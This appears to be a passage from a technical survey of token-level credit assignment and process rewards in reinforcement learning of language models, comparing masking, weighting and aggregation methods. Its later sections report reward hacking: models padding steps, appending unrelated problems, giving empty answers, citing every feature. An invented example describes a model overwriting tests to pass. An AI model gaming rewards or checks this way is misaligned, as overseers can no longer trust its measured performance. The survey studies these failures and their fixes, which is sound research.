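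PORT's constant of 1.5 strengthens the whole update, but the experiments have no control with uniform or random weights. In a small search over settings, raising that constant from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the gap in log-probability between better and worse responses on held-out pairs. Changing the constant that controls the differences between tokens, set to 0.3, had a much smaller effect. Much of PORT's gain may therefore come from larger updates. Zhu and colleagues tested no label-flip rate below 20%, so PORT's effect on clean labels is unknown.

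### Transfer to other tasks

Phi-4's pivotal pairs came almost entirely from multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, yet training on them raised its score on Arena-Hard's open-ended chat prompts by almost 10 points. This is the clearest sign of transfer among these methods, although the same training made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. GAW-PO's benchmarks also cover several fields, but its training pairs were general instruction data. Lin and colleagues trained and tested cDPO on the same two collections of problems, and Yoon and colleagues evaluated ConfPO only on chat benchmarks judged by models.

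Neither the Phi-4 report nor the cDPO experiments test for over-optimization or label noise. PORT flips labels at random or according to how close the two responses are in quality. A consistent bias, such as annotators always preferring the longer answer, would be a harder test, because the tokens that produce the extra length would actually cause the preference.

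## Does training on fewer tokens help or hurt generalization?

As the mixed results of Phi-4's pivotal pairs show, whether a method generalizes depends on what one measures. Papers on token selection use the word for at least four outcomes:

- Accuracy on new problems of the same kind, such as fresh competition problems after training on old ones.
- Transfer to other domains, such as programming after training on mathematics.
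- Diversity, the range of solutions a model finds when it answers the same problem many times.
- Stability, meaning that repeated training runs improve steadily and none of them collapses.

The standard measure of diversity is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A always solves one and never solves the other, while model B solves each of them half the time. Both have a pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, of 50%. With eight attempts, A still solves 50% of the problems, but B's expected share is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. Reinforcement learning depends on this diversity because a group of responses that are all wrong produces no update.

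However, pass@k is the same whether a model's correct answers use two methods or repeat one, and lucky guesses raise it when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 320 random guesses would include the correct answer 27% of the time.

### A random fifth of the tokens

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on a random 20% of the tokens. The model scored 42.60% on held-out mathematics problems, compared with 43.55% when trained on every token. That is 97.8% of the full-training score, or 96.4% when averaged over the last five checkpoints. A mask that keeps 20% of the tokens and matches full training has therefore not necessarily found the tokens that matter.

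A random mask includes every token with the same probability, so on average its update points in the same direction as the full one. It only adds noise. Li and colleagues estimate the average squared distance between the two gradients as

noise ≈ (1 − p)/p · V/T

where p is the share of tokens kept, T is the number of tokens and V is the average squared size of a token's gradient. For p = 0.2 the first factor is 4, which matters little when an update covers many thousands of tokens. For p = 0.01 it is 99. A mask based on entropy has no such guarantee, because it leaves out the same kinds of tokens every time.

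The 97.8% is a share of the final score. The random mask's share of the improvement from training is lower, because the untrained model already scores above zero. The random mask's reward on the training problems also lagged behind. Even so, matching full training with a fifth of the tokens is weak evidence that those tokens are special.

### Attention entropy and token entropy

Li and colleagues then selected tokens by where the model's attention goes. Before a language model predicts a token, each of its attention layers combines information from earlier positions, giving every position a weight. The weights add up to 1. If aⱼ is the weight on position j, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads, and N is the number of visible positions, the attention entropy is

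H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ / log N

Attention entropy is 0 when all of a token's attention is on one position and 1 when it is spread evenly over all available positions. A token that can attend to 1,000 positions and splits its attention equally among ten of them has an attention entropy of log 10 / log 1,000, or one third.

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, while attention entropy measures how widely it spreads its attention over earlier tokens. The two were only weakly correlated (−0.19) across 97,995 tokens. "Maybe" and "Wait" tend to have high token entropy and low attention entropy, whereas "divide" and "minus" tend to have the reverse.

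Averaging over the heads makes the measure somewhat less precise. If 20 heads each focus on a different position, their average looks diffuse even though each head's attention is concentrated.

### Stable training and collapse

Li and colleagues called the fifth of tokens in each response with the most concentrated attention "anchors" and the fifth with the most diffuse attention "explorers". The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on the full set of problems. These scores aren't comparable with the 42.60% and 43.55% above, which come from a smaller training set and different test samples.

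| Tokens trained | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (DAPO) | 5.8 | 34.2 | 25.7 | 71.8 | 34.39 |
| random 20% | 8.1 | 32.8 | 22.9 | 70.9 | 33.70 |
| 20% with highest token entropy | 1.8 | 33.7 | 27.5 | 74.4 | 34.35 |
| 20% with most concentrated attention | 5.6 | 30.5 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 31.72 |
| 20% with most diffuse attention, all runs | 4.6 | 20.2 | 16.8 | 46.8 | 22.10 |
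| 20% with most diffuse attention, surviving runs | 12.3 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 71.0 | 35.80 |
| all, with soft weights | 7.4 | 37.0 | 31.4 | 73.9 | 37.40 |

Training only on tokens with concentrated attention was stable but stopped improving earlier than training on all tokens. Training only on tokens with diffuse attention collapsed in five of eight runs, after about 22 steps on average, and the model often ended up giving very short answers. Judging from the averages, the collapsed runs scored about zero on AIME. The three surviving runs beat training on all tokens by 6.5 points on AIME, but Li and colleagues selected them after seeing which runs had failed. They therefore present the result as a hint that these tokens carry useful signal, not as a competitive method.

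Training on only the most uncertain tokens matched training on all tokens on average, with a lower score on AIME and a higher one on MATH. With the same base model and a similar mask, Zhao and colleagues instead found improvement on AIME but not on MATH500. The mask's effect on hard problems seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

The soft weights in the last row keep every token. At the start of training, the token with the most concentrated attention has a weight of 1 and the one with the most diffuse attention has a weight of 0. These weights gradually reverse over 80 steps. Halfway through, every token has a weight of 0.5, so all tokens get equal credit at half the full size.

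The weights raised the average from 34.39% to 37.40% when attention was measured in a shallow layer, to 37.15% with a middle layer, and to 37.35% with a deep layer. The middle-layer version outperformed full training in all three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The method also raised the average by 3.6 points on both Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B.

These gains are fairly consistent, but the reason for them is less clear. When Li and colleagues reversed the schedule, so that diffuse attention came first, the average was 36.85%, close to the 37.15% of the original order. The exception was AIME, where the reversed order scored 3.8% and the original 9.75%, a difference of about 14 correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight answers each). Always favoring diffuse attention averaged 35.8%, and always favoring concentrated attention averaged 34.3%, about the same as equal credit.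 Shifting the emphasis during training, in either direction, therefore seems to help the average. The experiments don't include a version that shuffles the soft weights among tokens, which would show how much the gains depend on attention.

Li and colleagues' baseline is also weak. It scored 5.8% on AIME 2024, while Wang and colleagues reached 33.3% by training the same base model with DAPO. Li and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens and accepted only boxed answers that matched the reference exactly, so their models may have partly learned to finish within the token limit and format the answer correctly.

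### From mathematics to programming

The best-known case for transfer comes from Wang and colleagues' entropy mask, which trains only on the most uncertain tokens. They trained Qwen3-32B on mathematics and tested it on LiveCodeBench programming problems from August 2024 to February 2025. Models trained on the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens did clearly better than the one trained on all tokens. They report the results as accuracy curves, smoothed over windows of ten because the scores varied so much, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

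They suggest that uncertain tokens may be linked to a model's ability to generalize. The result fits that idea, but it comes from one model and one benchmark, and programming problems require much the same step-by-step reasoning as mathematics. The masked model also wrote longer answers on mathematics, and if it reasoned for longer on the programming problems too, that could explain some of its advantage. Longer answers do seem to help this model, since its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5% to 68.1% after the length limit was raised from about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and training continued.

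Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not only where, But when*, tested a wider range of subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured commonsense reasoning with Winogrande, graduate-level science with GPQA-Diamond, and multistep reasoning about stories with MuSR. Besides a fixed entropy mask, they tried masks that change during training. A scheduled entropy mask starts with only the most uncertain tokens and gradually lowers its threshold until it includes all of them. An end-first schedule uses position instead. If τ is the progress of the schedule from 0 to 1, the token at position t of a response with T tokens gets credit when

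t/T ≥ 1 − τ

Training therefore starts at the end of each response and works backwards. The schedule ends after 80% of training, and the rest is ordinary GRPO.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| fixed entropy mask | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| scheduled entropy mask | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| end-first schedule | 67.5 | 67.1 |

Training on mathematics with ordinary GRPO, which gives every token equal credit, left the average score on other subjects unchanged. The fixed mask scored half a point lower than GRPO on mathematics and half a point higher on the other subjects, but these differences are too small to mean much without repeated runs. The results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that the mask helps small models little, and they suggest that the LiveCodeBench result may not extend to small models either.

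### Starting at the end of the response

The end-first schedule gained more than two points over GRPO on both kinds of test. On Qwen3-8B it gained about one point on each. Zhang and colleagues argue that early tokens are hard to judge while the model still carries out its plans unreliably, so it makes sense to train the later steps first. Training from beginning to end was unstable.

Li and colleagues' position controls fit this reasoning. Training on only the first fifth of each response for the whole run almost completely failed. Training on only the last fifth worked better, but performance stayed well below full training and got worse late in the run. Training on late tokens may still be useful at the start of a run, even though it works poorly when continued throughout.

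The length of the schedule matters a lot. When it ended after 20% or 40% of training, the model did worse than with GRPO on GPQA-Diamond and on HMMT, a mathematics competition. The GPQA-Diamond score was 60.1% when the schedule ended after 80% of training, but 55.5% when it ended after 95%, within a tenth of a point of GRPO's score. Such a narrow peak could be partly noise. GPQA-Diamond and HMMT are also among the benchmarks for the main results, so if Zhang and colleagues chose 80% because of its scores on them, that choice inflates the reported gain.

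A schedule that added tokens at random was also unstable, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' success with a random 20% of tokens. The schedule starts with almost no tokens, so by the noise formula its first updates are far noisier than those of a constant 20% mask, which likely explains the difference. The instability may come more from having so few tokens than from choosing them at random.

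Zhang and colleagues also suggest that scheduling improves the reasoning itself, but their example doesn't show this. The model has to find where a parabola meets a copy of itself rotated 60° counterclockwise. The model trained with GRPO makes a sign error, gets an answer in the wrong form, and switches to a clockwise rotation to reach the correct number. The model trained with the schedule sets up the right equation, but its solution contains two errors that cancel. It substitutes x = √3t/2 where its factorization needs x = √3t, and then loses the extra factor of one half while simplifying.

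### Entropy during training

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from their mask to exploration. Keeping the top 20% of tokens led to higher average token entropy during training than keeping 10%, 50% or all of them. In a separate test without training, making Qwen3-8B sample more randomly at uncertain positions gave much better AIME scores than doing so at the other positions, where the added randomness could produce nonsense.

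Giving uncertain tokens extra weight doesn't always preserve entropy, however. Zhang and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly under a fixed rule that increases the advantage of uncertain tokens. They report that phasing the rule out over time preserved 33.9% more entropy. The end-first schedule, which selects tokens without considering entropy, also kept entropy higher than GRPO did.

Entropy is only an indirect sign of diversity, since a model that splits its probability between synonyms has high entropy without having a second way to solve the problem. Pass@k is a more direct measure, and He, Wu and colleagues saw the loss of variety in pass@256 when they reinforced only confident tokens.

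### Why imitation may need the opposite mask

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often as preparation for reinforcement learning. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) exclude from this stage the uncertain tokens that Wang and colleagues keep in reinforcement learning.

The two choices are compatible because the training signals differ. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two valid methods. Imitating a worked solution that uses the first method makes the model more likely to use it, even if the second works just as well. In reinforcement learning, the model samples both methods, and if they succeed equally often, the updates cancel on average. Imitation also produces the largest updates where the model is uncertain, because less likely tokens have larger gradients.

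EKSFT masks the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and the 20% where the model's KL divergence from its starting point is largest. The two sets overlap, so together they cover about 27% of the tokens. At those positions, training replaces the imitation target with two mild regularizers, one that keeps entropy high and one that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,000 worked solutions and then trained them with DAPO on 43,000 other problems. The table shows average scores, in percent, across four competition benchmarks.

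| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@32 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 29.7 | 55.8 | 31.2 | 60.6 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 41.0 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| EKSFT | 41.7 | 68.4 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| DAPO only | 43.4 | 66.2 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| ordinary fine-tuning, then DAPO | 45.8 | 70.2 | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| EKSFT, then DAPO | 47.4 | 75.8 | 51.1 | 78.3 |

After reinforcement learning, EKSFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on both models, by 1.6 to 2.8 points in accuracy and 5.6 points in pass@32. Three of the four benchmarks are small competitions, where one problem is worth about 3 points of pass@32, so the 5.6-point gap comes from a handful of problems.

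With more attempts per problem, a model can do worse after ordinary fine-tuning than it did before. On AIME 2025, the fine-tuned 8B model scored lower than the untrained one beyond about 140 attempts. EKSFT had the highest pass@k beyond 32 attempts on the 8B model and beyond 250 on the 4B model. With this many attempts, guessing may account for part of the difference.

The mask alone doesn't produce these gains. Averaging Liu and colleagues' results for each part of the method, before reinforcement learning, gives the following:

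| Fine-tuning | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@32 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 41.0 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| mask only | 39.4 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 67.0 |
| regularization only, on all tokens | 39.2 | 63.6 | 40.5 | 66.2 |
| mask with regularization (EKSFT) | 41.7 | 68.4 | 43.1 | 71.8 |

Using either the mask or the regularization alone lowered accuracy on the 4B model and pass@32 on the 8B model. Only the combination improved every score. A random mask over 10% of the tokens, with the same regularization, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the 4B model and lowered its AIME accuracy from 46.3% to 35.0%. This surprisingly large loss for so few tokens could mean that raising the entropy of confident tokens is harmful, but regularizing every token lowered the same score only to 41.7%, so the random-mask run may also have been unlucky.

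EKSFT changed the model's parameters less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but small changes don't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. DFT, which gives more weight to likely tokens, changed the parameters even less. Yet training the 4B model with DFT on one set of tool-use tasks lowered its score on another set from 82.4% to 70.5%, while training with EKSFT raised it to 86.2%.

### Token choice, step size and regularization

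The choice of tokens clearly matters when training ignores the rest. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on the lowest-entropy tokens stayed near zero on most measures, and their answers shrank to almost nothing. This doesn't establish that the choice of tokens is why some methods beat giving every token equal credit, because a mask or weighting also changes the size of the update, how much the model explores and how far it moves from its starting point.

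Li and colleagues tested whether update size explains the contrast between tokens with concentrated attention and tokens with diffuse attention by averaging the masked loss in two ways. Dividing by the number of selected tokens makes the loss about five times as large as dividing by the length of the whole response. Training on tokens with concentrated attention was stable either way, while training on tokens with diffuse attention was weak with the smaller loss and erratic with the larger one. Update size therefore doesn't explain the contrast. Their optimizer, AdamW, also largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient, so some of the difference in results between the two averaging methods may be variation between runs.

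Le, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, do attribute their gains to smaller gradients. Their method, TR-GRPO, gives more weight to likely tokens, roughly the opposite of the entropy mask. On knights-and-knaves puzzles, it raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model from 39% to 63%. Reversing the weights gave about the same accuracy as GRPO. The argument starts from a bound on the loss on new problems:

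loss on new problems ≤ worst training loss within distance ρ of the parameters + small terms

To first order, that worst loss is the training loss plus ρ times the size of its gradient. Giving unlikely tokens less weight shrinks the gradient, which should tighten the bound.

The weights change the loss whose gradient Le and colleagues measure, which weakens their argument. Halving every weight would halve that gradient without making the model any better. Smaller gradients don't consistently go with better results either, since Zhang and colleagues' scheduled runs had much larger gradients than GRPO early in training and still did better on new problems. The bound also covers only new problems from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't apply to transfer.

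TR-GRPO also changes clipping, because it multiplies the probability ratio by the token's weight before clipping. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a weight of 1.3 in a correct response gets no reinforcement from the reward unless its probability has already fallen, so the method may drop some of the tokens it is supposed to favour. Reversing the weights shows that the direction of the weighting matters, but not whether the weighting works through smaller gradients or through clipping.

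Regularization can also concentrate change on particular tokens without changing how reward is credited. Many training setups penalize KL divergence from the starting model. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) multiply this penalty at each token by a power of the starting model's certainty, so that the model can change more where it was unsure. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. The model's mistakes clustered at a few tokens where it treated the longer number as a shorter one, and a mistake there always led to a wrong sum. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right token often rose and then fell back to its starting level. The adjusted penalty kept that probability high and gave much better accuracy.

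## How do models exploit step-by-step rewards?

Most of the methods discussed so far redistribute a reward that comes from checking the final answer. A process reward model also scores intermediate steps, and the model being trained can raise those scores without getting closer to the answer. When Singh and colleagues trained on step scores alone, accuracy fell to 4.3%. The way training combines the scores partly determines how the model exploits them.

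### Sums, averages and minimums

Suppose a scorer rates the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The model could pad the solution with four trivial restatements that score 0.9 each, or it could write the first step and stop.

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full solution | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| padded solution | 6.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| first step only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

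Padding a solution with extra steps more than doubles the sum of its step rewards. It also raises the average slightly, but the average is highest when the model stops before the difficult step. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, because an extra step can never raise it, but like the product, it still rewards leaving out the weakest step. Potential-based shaping doesn't reward padding, because it rewards only changes in a score.

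### From sums to minimums

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared using the sum of step rewards with using their minimum in reinforcement learning. They trained a process reward model on human labels of solution steps, then used it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. The reward model gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones.

When step scores are summed, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one nine-step response, the first three steps only describe a plan, and the scorer rated them highly. It rated four of the six working steps that follow as wrong. Before a baseline is subtracted, the three planning steps have credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and all six working steps have negative credits, so the update teaches the model to plan rather than solve the problem.

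Their method, PURE, first rescales each score rᵢ:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. Every step up to the worst one then gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. The nine-step example uses a larger T of 1. All its credits become negative, and the first step that the scorer rated as wrong gets the lowest.

When step rewards were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when a verifier also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, below the 39.5% the model scored before training. When training used the minimum step reward instead of the sum, the best checkpoint reached 49.3% with process rewards alone, compared with 48.3% for verifier rewards alone. Combining the minimum with verified answers for a tenth of the problems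 gave 53.3%, but nine-tenths of the 5-point lead over verifier rewards alone came from one benchmark, AMC23.

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the scores:

- **Planning without solving.** This happened with sums, as the example suggests.
- **One very long step.** This came from a baseline that subtracted the group's average step score once for every remaining step. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each have scores adding up to 0.6, the first step of a two-step response gets 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, while the first step of an eight-step response gets 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. PURE avoids this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.
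- **No solution at all.** Models answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or left the answer empty. The scorer reads from left to right, so it rates a harmless opening highly without any information about whether a solution follows.

Using minimums didn't prevent the empty answers. In the main run trained only on process rewards, the process reward rose at step 270 while the verifier's reward dropped sharply. Every run without a verifier eventually failed this way. Training stayed stable when a tenth of the problems had verified answers.

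One run with verified answers, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, still collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, the verifier accepted no responses that were highly repetitive or cut off at the length limit. It accepted some at step 361, and accuracy fell sharply within five updates. Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on rewarding these repetitive but "correct" answers, but withholding that reward hardly helped. They found that the model switched to forms of repetition that their detector missed, but the repetition could also have been a symptom of a collapse with another cause.

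### Appended problems and inflated steps

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a scorer that checks each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the verdict alone, with equal credit for every token. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The model attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the scorer approved the added solution. A scorer trained to give only a verdict also failed, after about 400 training steps. They prevented this by giving no reward to responses with more than one boxed answer or with any text after the answer.

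Using the step ratings directly led to other exploits. One formula combined the share of steps rated correct, k out of n, with the verdict y, which is 1 or 0:

reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

The model learned to split simple operations into many steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270. If the scorer rejects two steps in both versions, the fraction of accepted steps (k/n) rises from 17/19 to 37/39, which adds only 0.02 to the reward. But when every response in a group has the same verdict, GRPO scales up such small differences, as it does with a small bonus for brevity.

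Another formula, selective advantage, removes the penalty from steps rated correct in failed solutions and the reward from steps rated incorrect in successful ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The scorer missed most errors in long solutions, so the formula could remove most of the penalty from a long failed solution.

A formula taken from earlier work had the opposite effect and led the model to put its whole solution in one step. The formula gives each correct step a reward of 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, and subtracts the average reward over all steps in the group. If that average is 0.1, each step of a correct ten-step solution gets 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while a correct one-step solution gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Subtracting this baseline effectively penalizes each step, as does the baseline that PURE avoids.

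With the format rules in place, training on the verdict alone gave an average score of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the true answers. On the three benchmarks used to compare formulas, selective advantage scored 44.0% and the verdict alone scored 41.1%, while the formula with k/n did worst. A learned scorer can therefore be a useful reward, but in these experiments it needed protection against several exploits.

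### Rewards that can only subtract

Models can also pad their responses by repeating themselves. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two existing kinds of process reward model, one that rates each step separately and one that learns to rank steps by their value. With both, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The responses grew long and repetitive, with a repetition score close to the maximum of 1.

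Their alternative, conditional reward modelling, predicts h(t), the probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step t if it has been right so far. The estimated probability that a response with T steps is right throughout is then

S = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). This reward is never positive, so repetition can't earn anything. Ten extra steps with h = 0.02 each would lower the total by 0.20.

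Models trained this way didn't become repetitive. Without a verifier, they averaged 48.5% across the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues report, compared with 42.2% for PURE, 36.9% for the ordinary process reward model and 43.7% for training on verifier rewards alone.

Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, which preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward. That guarantee helps little here because, without a verifier, there is no original reward. The step rewards add up to log S, where S is the scorer's estimate of how likely the response is to be right. A model can raise this total by solving the problem or by writing text that the scorer wrongly rates as safe. An empty response would receive the maximum total, zero. The models didn't collapse into empty responses in the experiments, perhaps because the scorer's training ties the total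 for each solution to whether its final answer was correct.

### Too many checks and no finished edit

Step rewards can also encourage a useful behaviour so much that the model doesn't finish the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. The model had to select, order and trim shots, and add sound and transitions, which the paper calls the fine cut. A Gemini model rated every turn, and training added 0.5 times the normalized rating to the advantage from the finished edit. In another version, the 0.5 weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

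| Training | Ran out of budget | Tool calls | Fine-cut score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5% | 61 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| outcome reward only | 0.3% | 52 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| fixed process weight | 44.1% | 166 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| decayed process weight | 6.2% | 100 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model went on inspecting footage and calling tools, and often hit its limit before delivering a result. Decaying the weight restored performance on the three shorter tasks, with an average of 0.568 compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, and clearly improved performance on the fine cut.

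Summing can't explain this failure, because each turn's process credit comes from its own rating minus the average rating of the same turn number in other responses to the task. That average leaves out responses that have already finished, so a 60th turn is compared only with other 60th turns. The process reward therefore gives no advantage to a response that finished in 40 turns.

Zhao and colleagues chose when to decay the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. The schedule may therefore need retuning for other tasks, but the result shows that the same ratings can help training early on and harm it later.

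### Comparing a flawed reward with an exact one

Most of these studies can reliably measure only whether the final answer is right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task in which a program can also score the reasoning exactly. An access policy allows or blocks a tool call based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, and a four-billion-parameter model explains the decision in a few sentences. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision.

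Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model on seven kinds of degraded reward and scored every response with the exact reward. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites. One of the degraded rewards, the sufficiency reward, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so citing every feature always satisfies it. One response from late in training cites eight features when only three matter. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its exact score is 0.55, but the sufficiency reward gives it 1.

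The model started with an exact score of 0.731 on policies held out from training. The table shows the score after 150 steps, with two numbers where there were two runs.

| Reward used in training | Exact score |
|---|---|
| exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 |
| recall without precision | 0.692 |
| correct decision only | 0.714 |
| 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
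| one policy rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| citations read by a language model | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed reward was 0.940 on the held-out policies when the exact score had dropped to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem.

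Random errors did about as much damage but produced no exploit. The average number of cited features fell from 5.8 to 4.3 in one run and rose only from 3.9 to 4.5 in the other, and the noisy reward underestimated the true quality of the explanations. A fall in true quality is therefore not enough to identify reward hacking, which is distinguished by the training reward rising while true quality falls.

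Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each reward before training by measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency reward preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and the reward with a missing rule at most about 4%. At the same rate of wrong preferences, and after accounting for steps that produced no update, rewards that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that underestimated it. A second implementation reproduced the direction of this difference but not the size of the damage. The sufficiency reward lowered the exact score by about 0.22 in the original runs and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ten further runs.

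Every token in an explanation received equal credit in these experiments. A model can therefore exploit a reward without summed scores or token weights, as long as the reward has a flaw the model can find.

### Does centring make step rewards harder to exploit?

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a process reward model only when the verifier gives no signal. If a group contains both correct and wrong responses, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If all the responses are wrong, each token in step j of response i gets the credit

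Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − c̄) / σ

Here cᵢⱼ is the sum of the scores from step j to the end of the response, and c̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of c over all steps in the group.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the credits stay the same if you add the same amount to every score c in the group or multiply every c by the same positive factor. They argue that this makes the method harder to exploit, because a style that inflates all the scores equally gains nothing. The proof is correct, but GRPO already has this property when each response has a single score, since it also subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

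The proof doesn't cover padding either. Suppose a group has one response of two steps and another of four, and every step scores 0.9. Adding each step's score to those of the steps after it gives sums of 1.8 and 0.9 in the short response and 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 in the long one, with a mean of 1.95. Before division by σ, the first step gets −0.15 in the short response and +1.65 in the long one. Raising every step score by 0.1 would widen the gap, because the longer response has more steps to which the increase applies.

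The experiments separate the effects of the gate and the centred credits. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The product method multiplies the step scores to get one reward for the whole response.

| Method | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| product of step scores | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| product, with gate | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| centred step credits, without gate | 34.0 | 21.7 |
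| VeriGate (both) | 41.6 | 27.8 |

Without the gate, centred step credits do far better than the product, which partly supports the claim. But they still do worse than GRPO, which uses no process rewards. Adding the gate to the product removes most of the difference between the product and VeriGate.

The product method's responses averaged 0.51 under the process reward model used in training but 0.03 under a second one, a clear sign of overfitting to the first. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.20 and 0.14. However, the two methods' verifier rewards were almost identical, at 0.017 and 0.016, so VeriGate's higher score from the second model didn't come with more correct answers.

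### Scorer, aggregation or weighting?

The change that stops a failure gives a good indication of where it came from:

| Failure | Change that addressed it | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| planning without solving | minimum instead of sum | aggregation |
| whole solution in one step | baseline that doesn't charge per step | aggregation |
| "Thank you" or an empty answer | verified answers for some problems | scorer |
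| appended problem | format rules | scorer |
| citing every feature | a reward that includes precision | scorer |
| endless checking in video edits | decaying the process weight | weighting |

Step inflation occurs because the ratio k/n rewards easy steps and because the scorer misses errors when solutions get long. The cause of repetition is harder to identify, because conditional reward modelling changed both how the scorer was trained and how its scores were combined. The VeriGate experiments suggest that the scorer alone can favour length. Multiplying scores discourages extra steps, but among the product method's wrong answers, high-scoring ones were generally longer than low-scoring ones.

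Better aggregation can delay a scorer's failures without removing them. In PURE, replacing sums with minimums postponed the collapse from training step 25 to step 270, when the model began exploiting the high scores that the scorer also gave to empty answers. Minimums also concentrate credit on a single score, so one mistaken rating can penalize every step before it. Adding an outcome reward doesn't reliably prevent models from exploiting the process reward either. The video-editing model received an outcome reward on every task and still learned to work without finishing.

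## Does finer credit speed up the exploitation of a flawed final check?

Step ratings give a model a second score to exploit, as happened when Zhao and colleagues trained a model to edit film trailers. Token credit calculated from the final reward adds no second score, but it reflects any flaw in the final check, so more precise credit could make a model learn to exploit that flaw sooner.

### A worked example of a loophole

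The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A model writes programs that have to pass a set of tests. At one token, it begins either an honest solution or code that overwrites the tests. It tries honestly 90% of the time and passes 30% of those checks. It takes the loophole 10% of the time and always passes. Its overall chance of passing is

V = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37

The exact advantage at that token is 1 − 0.37 = +0.63 for the loophole and 0.30 − 0.37 = −0.07 for honesty.

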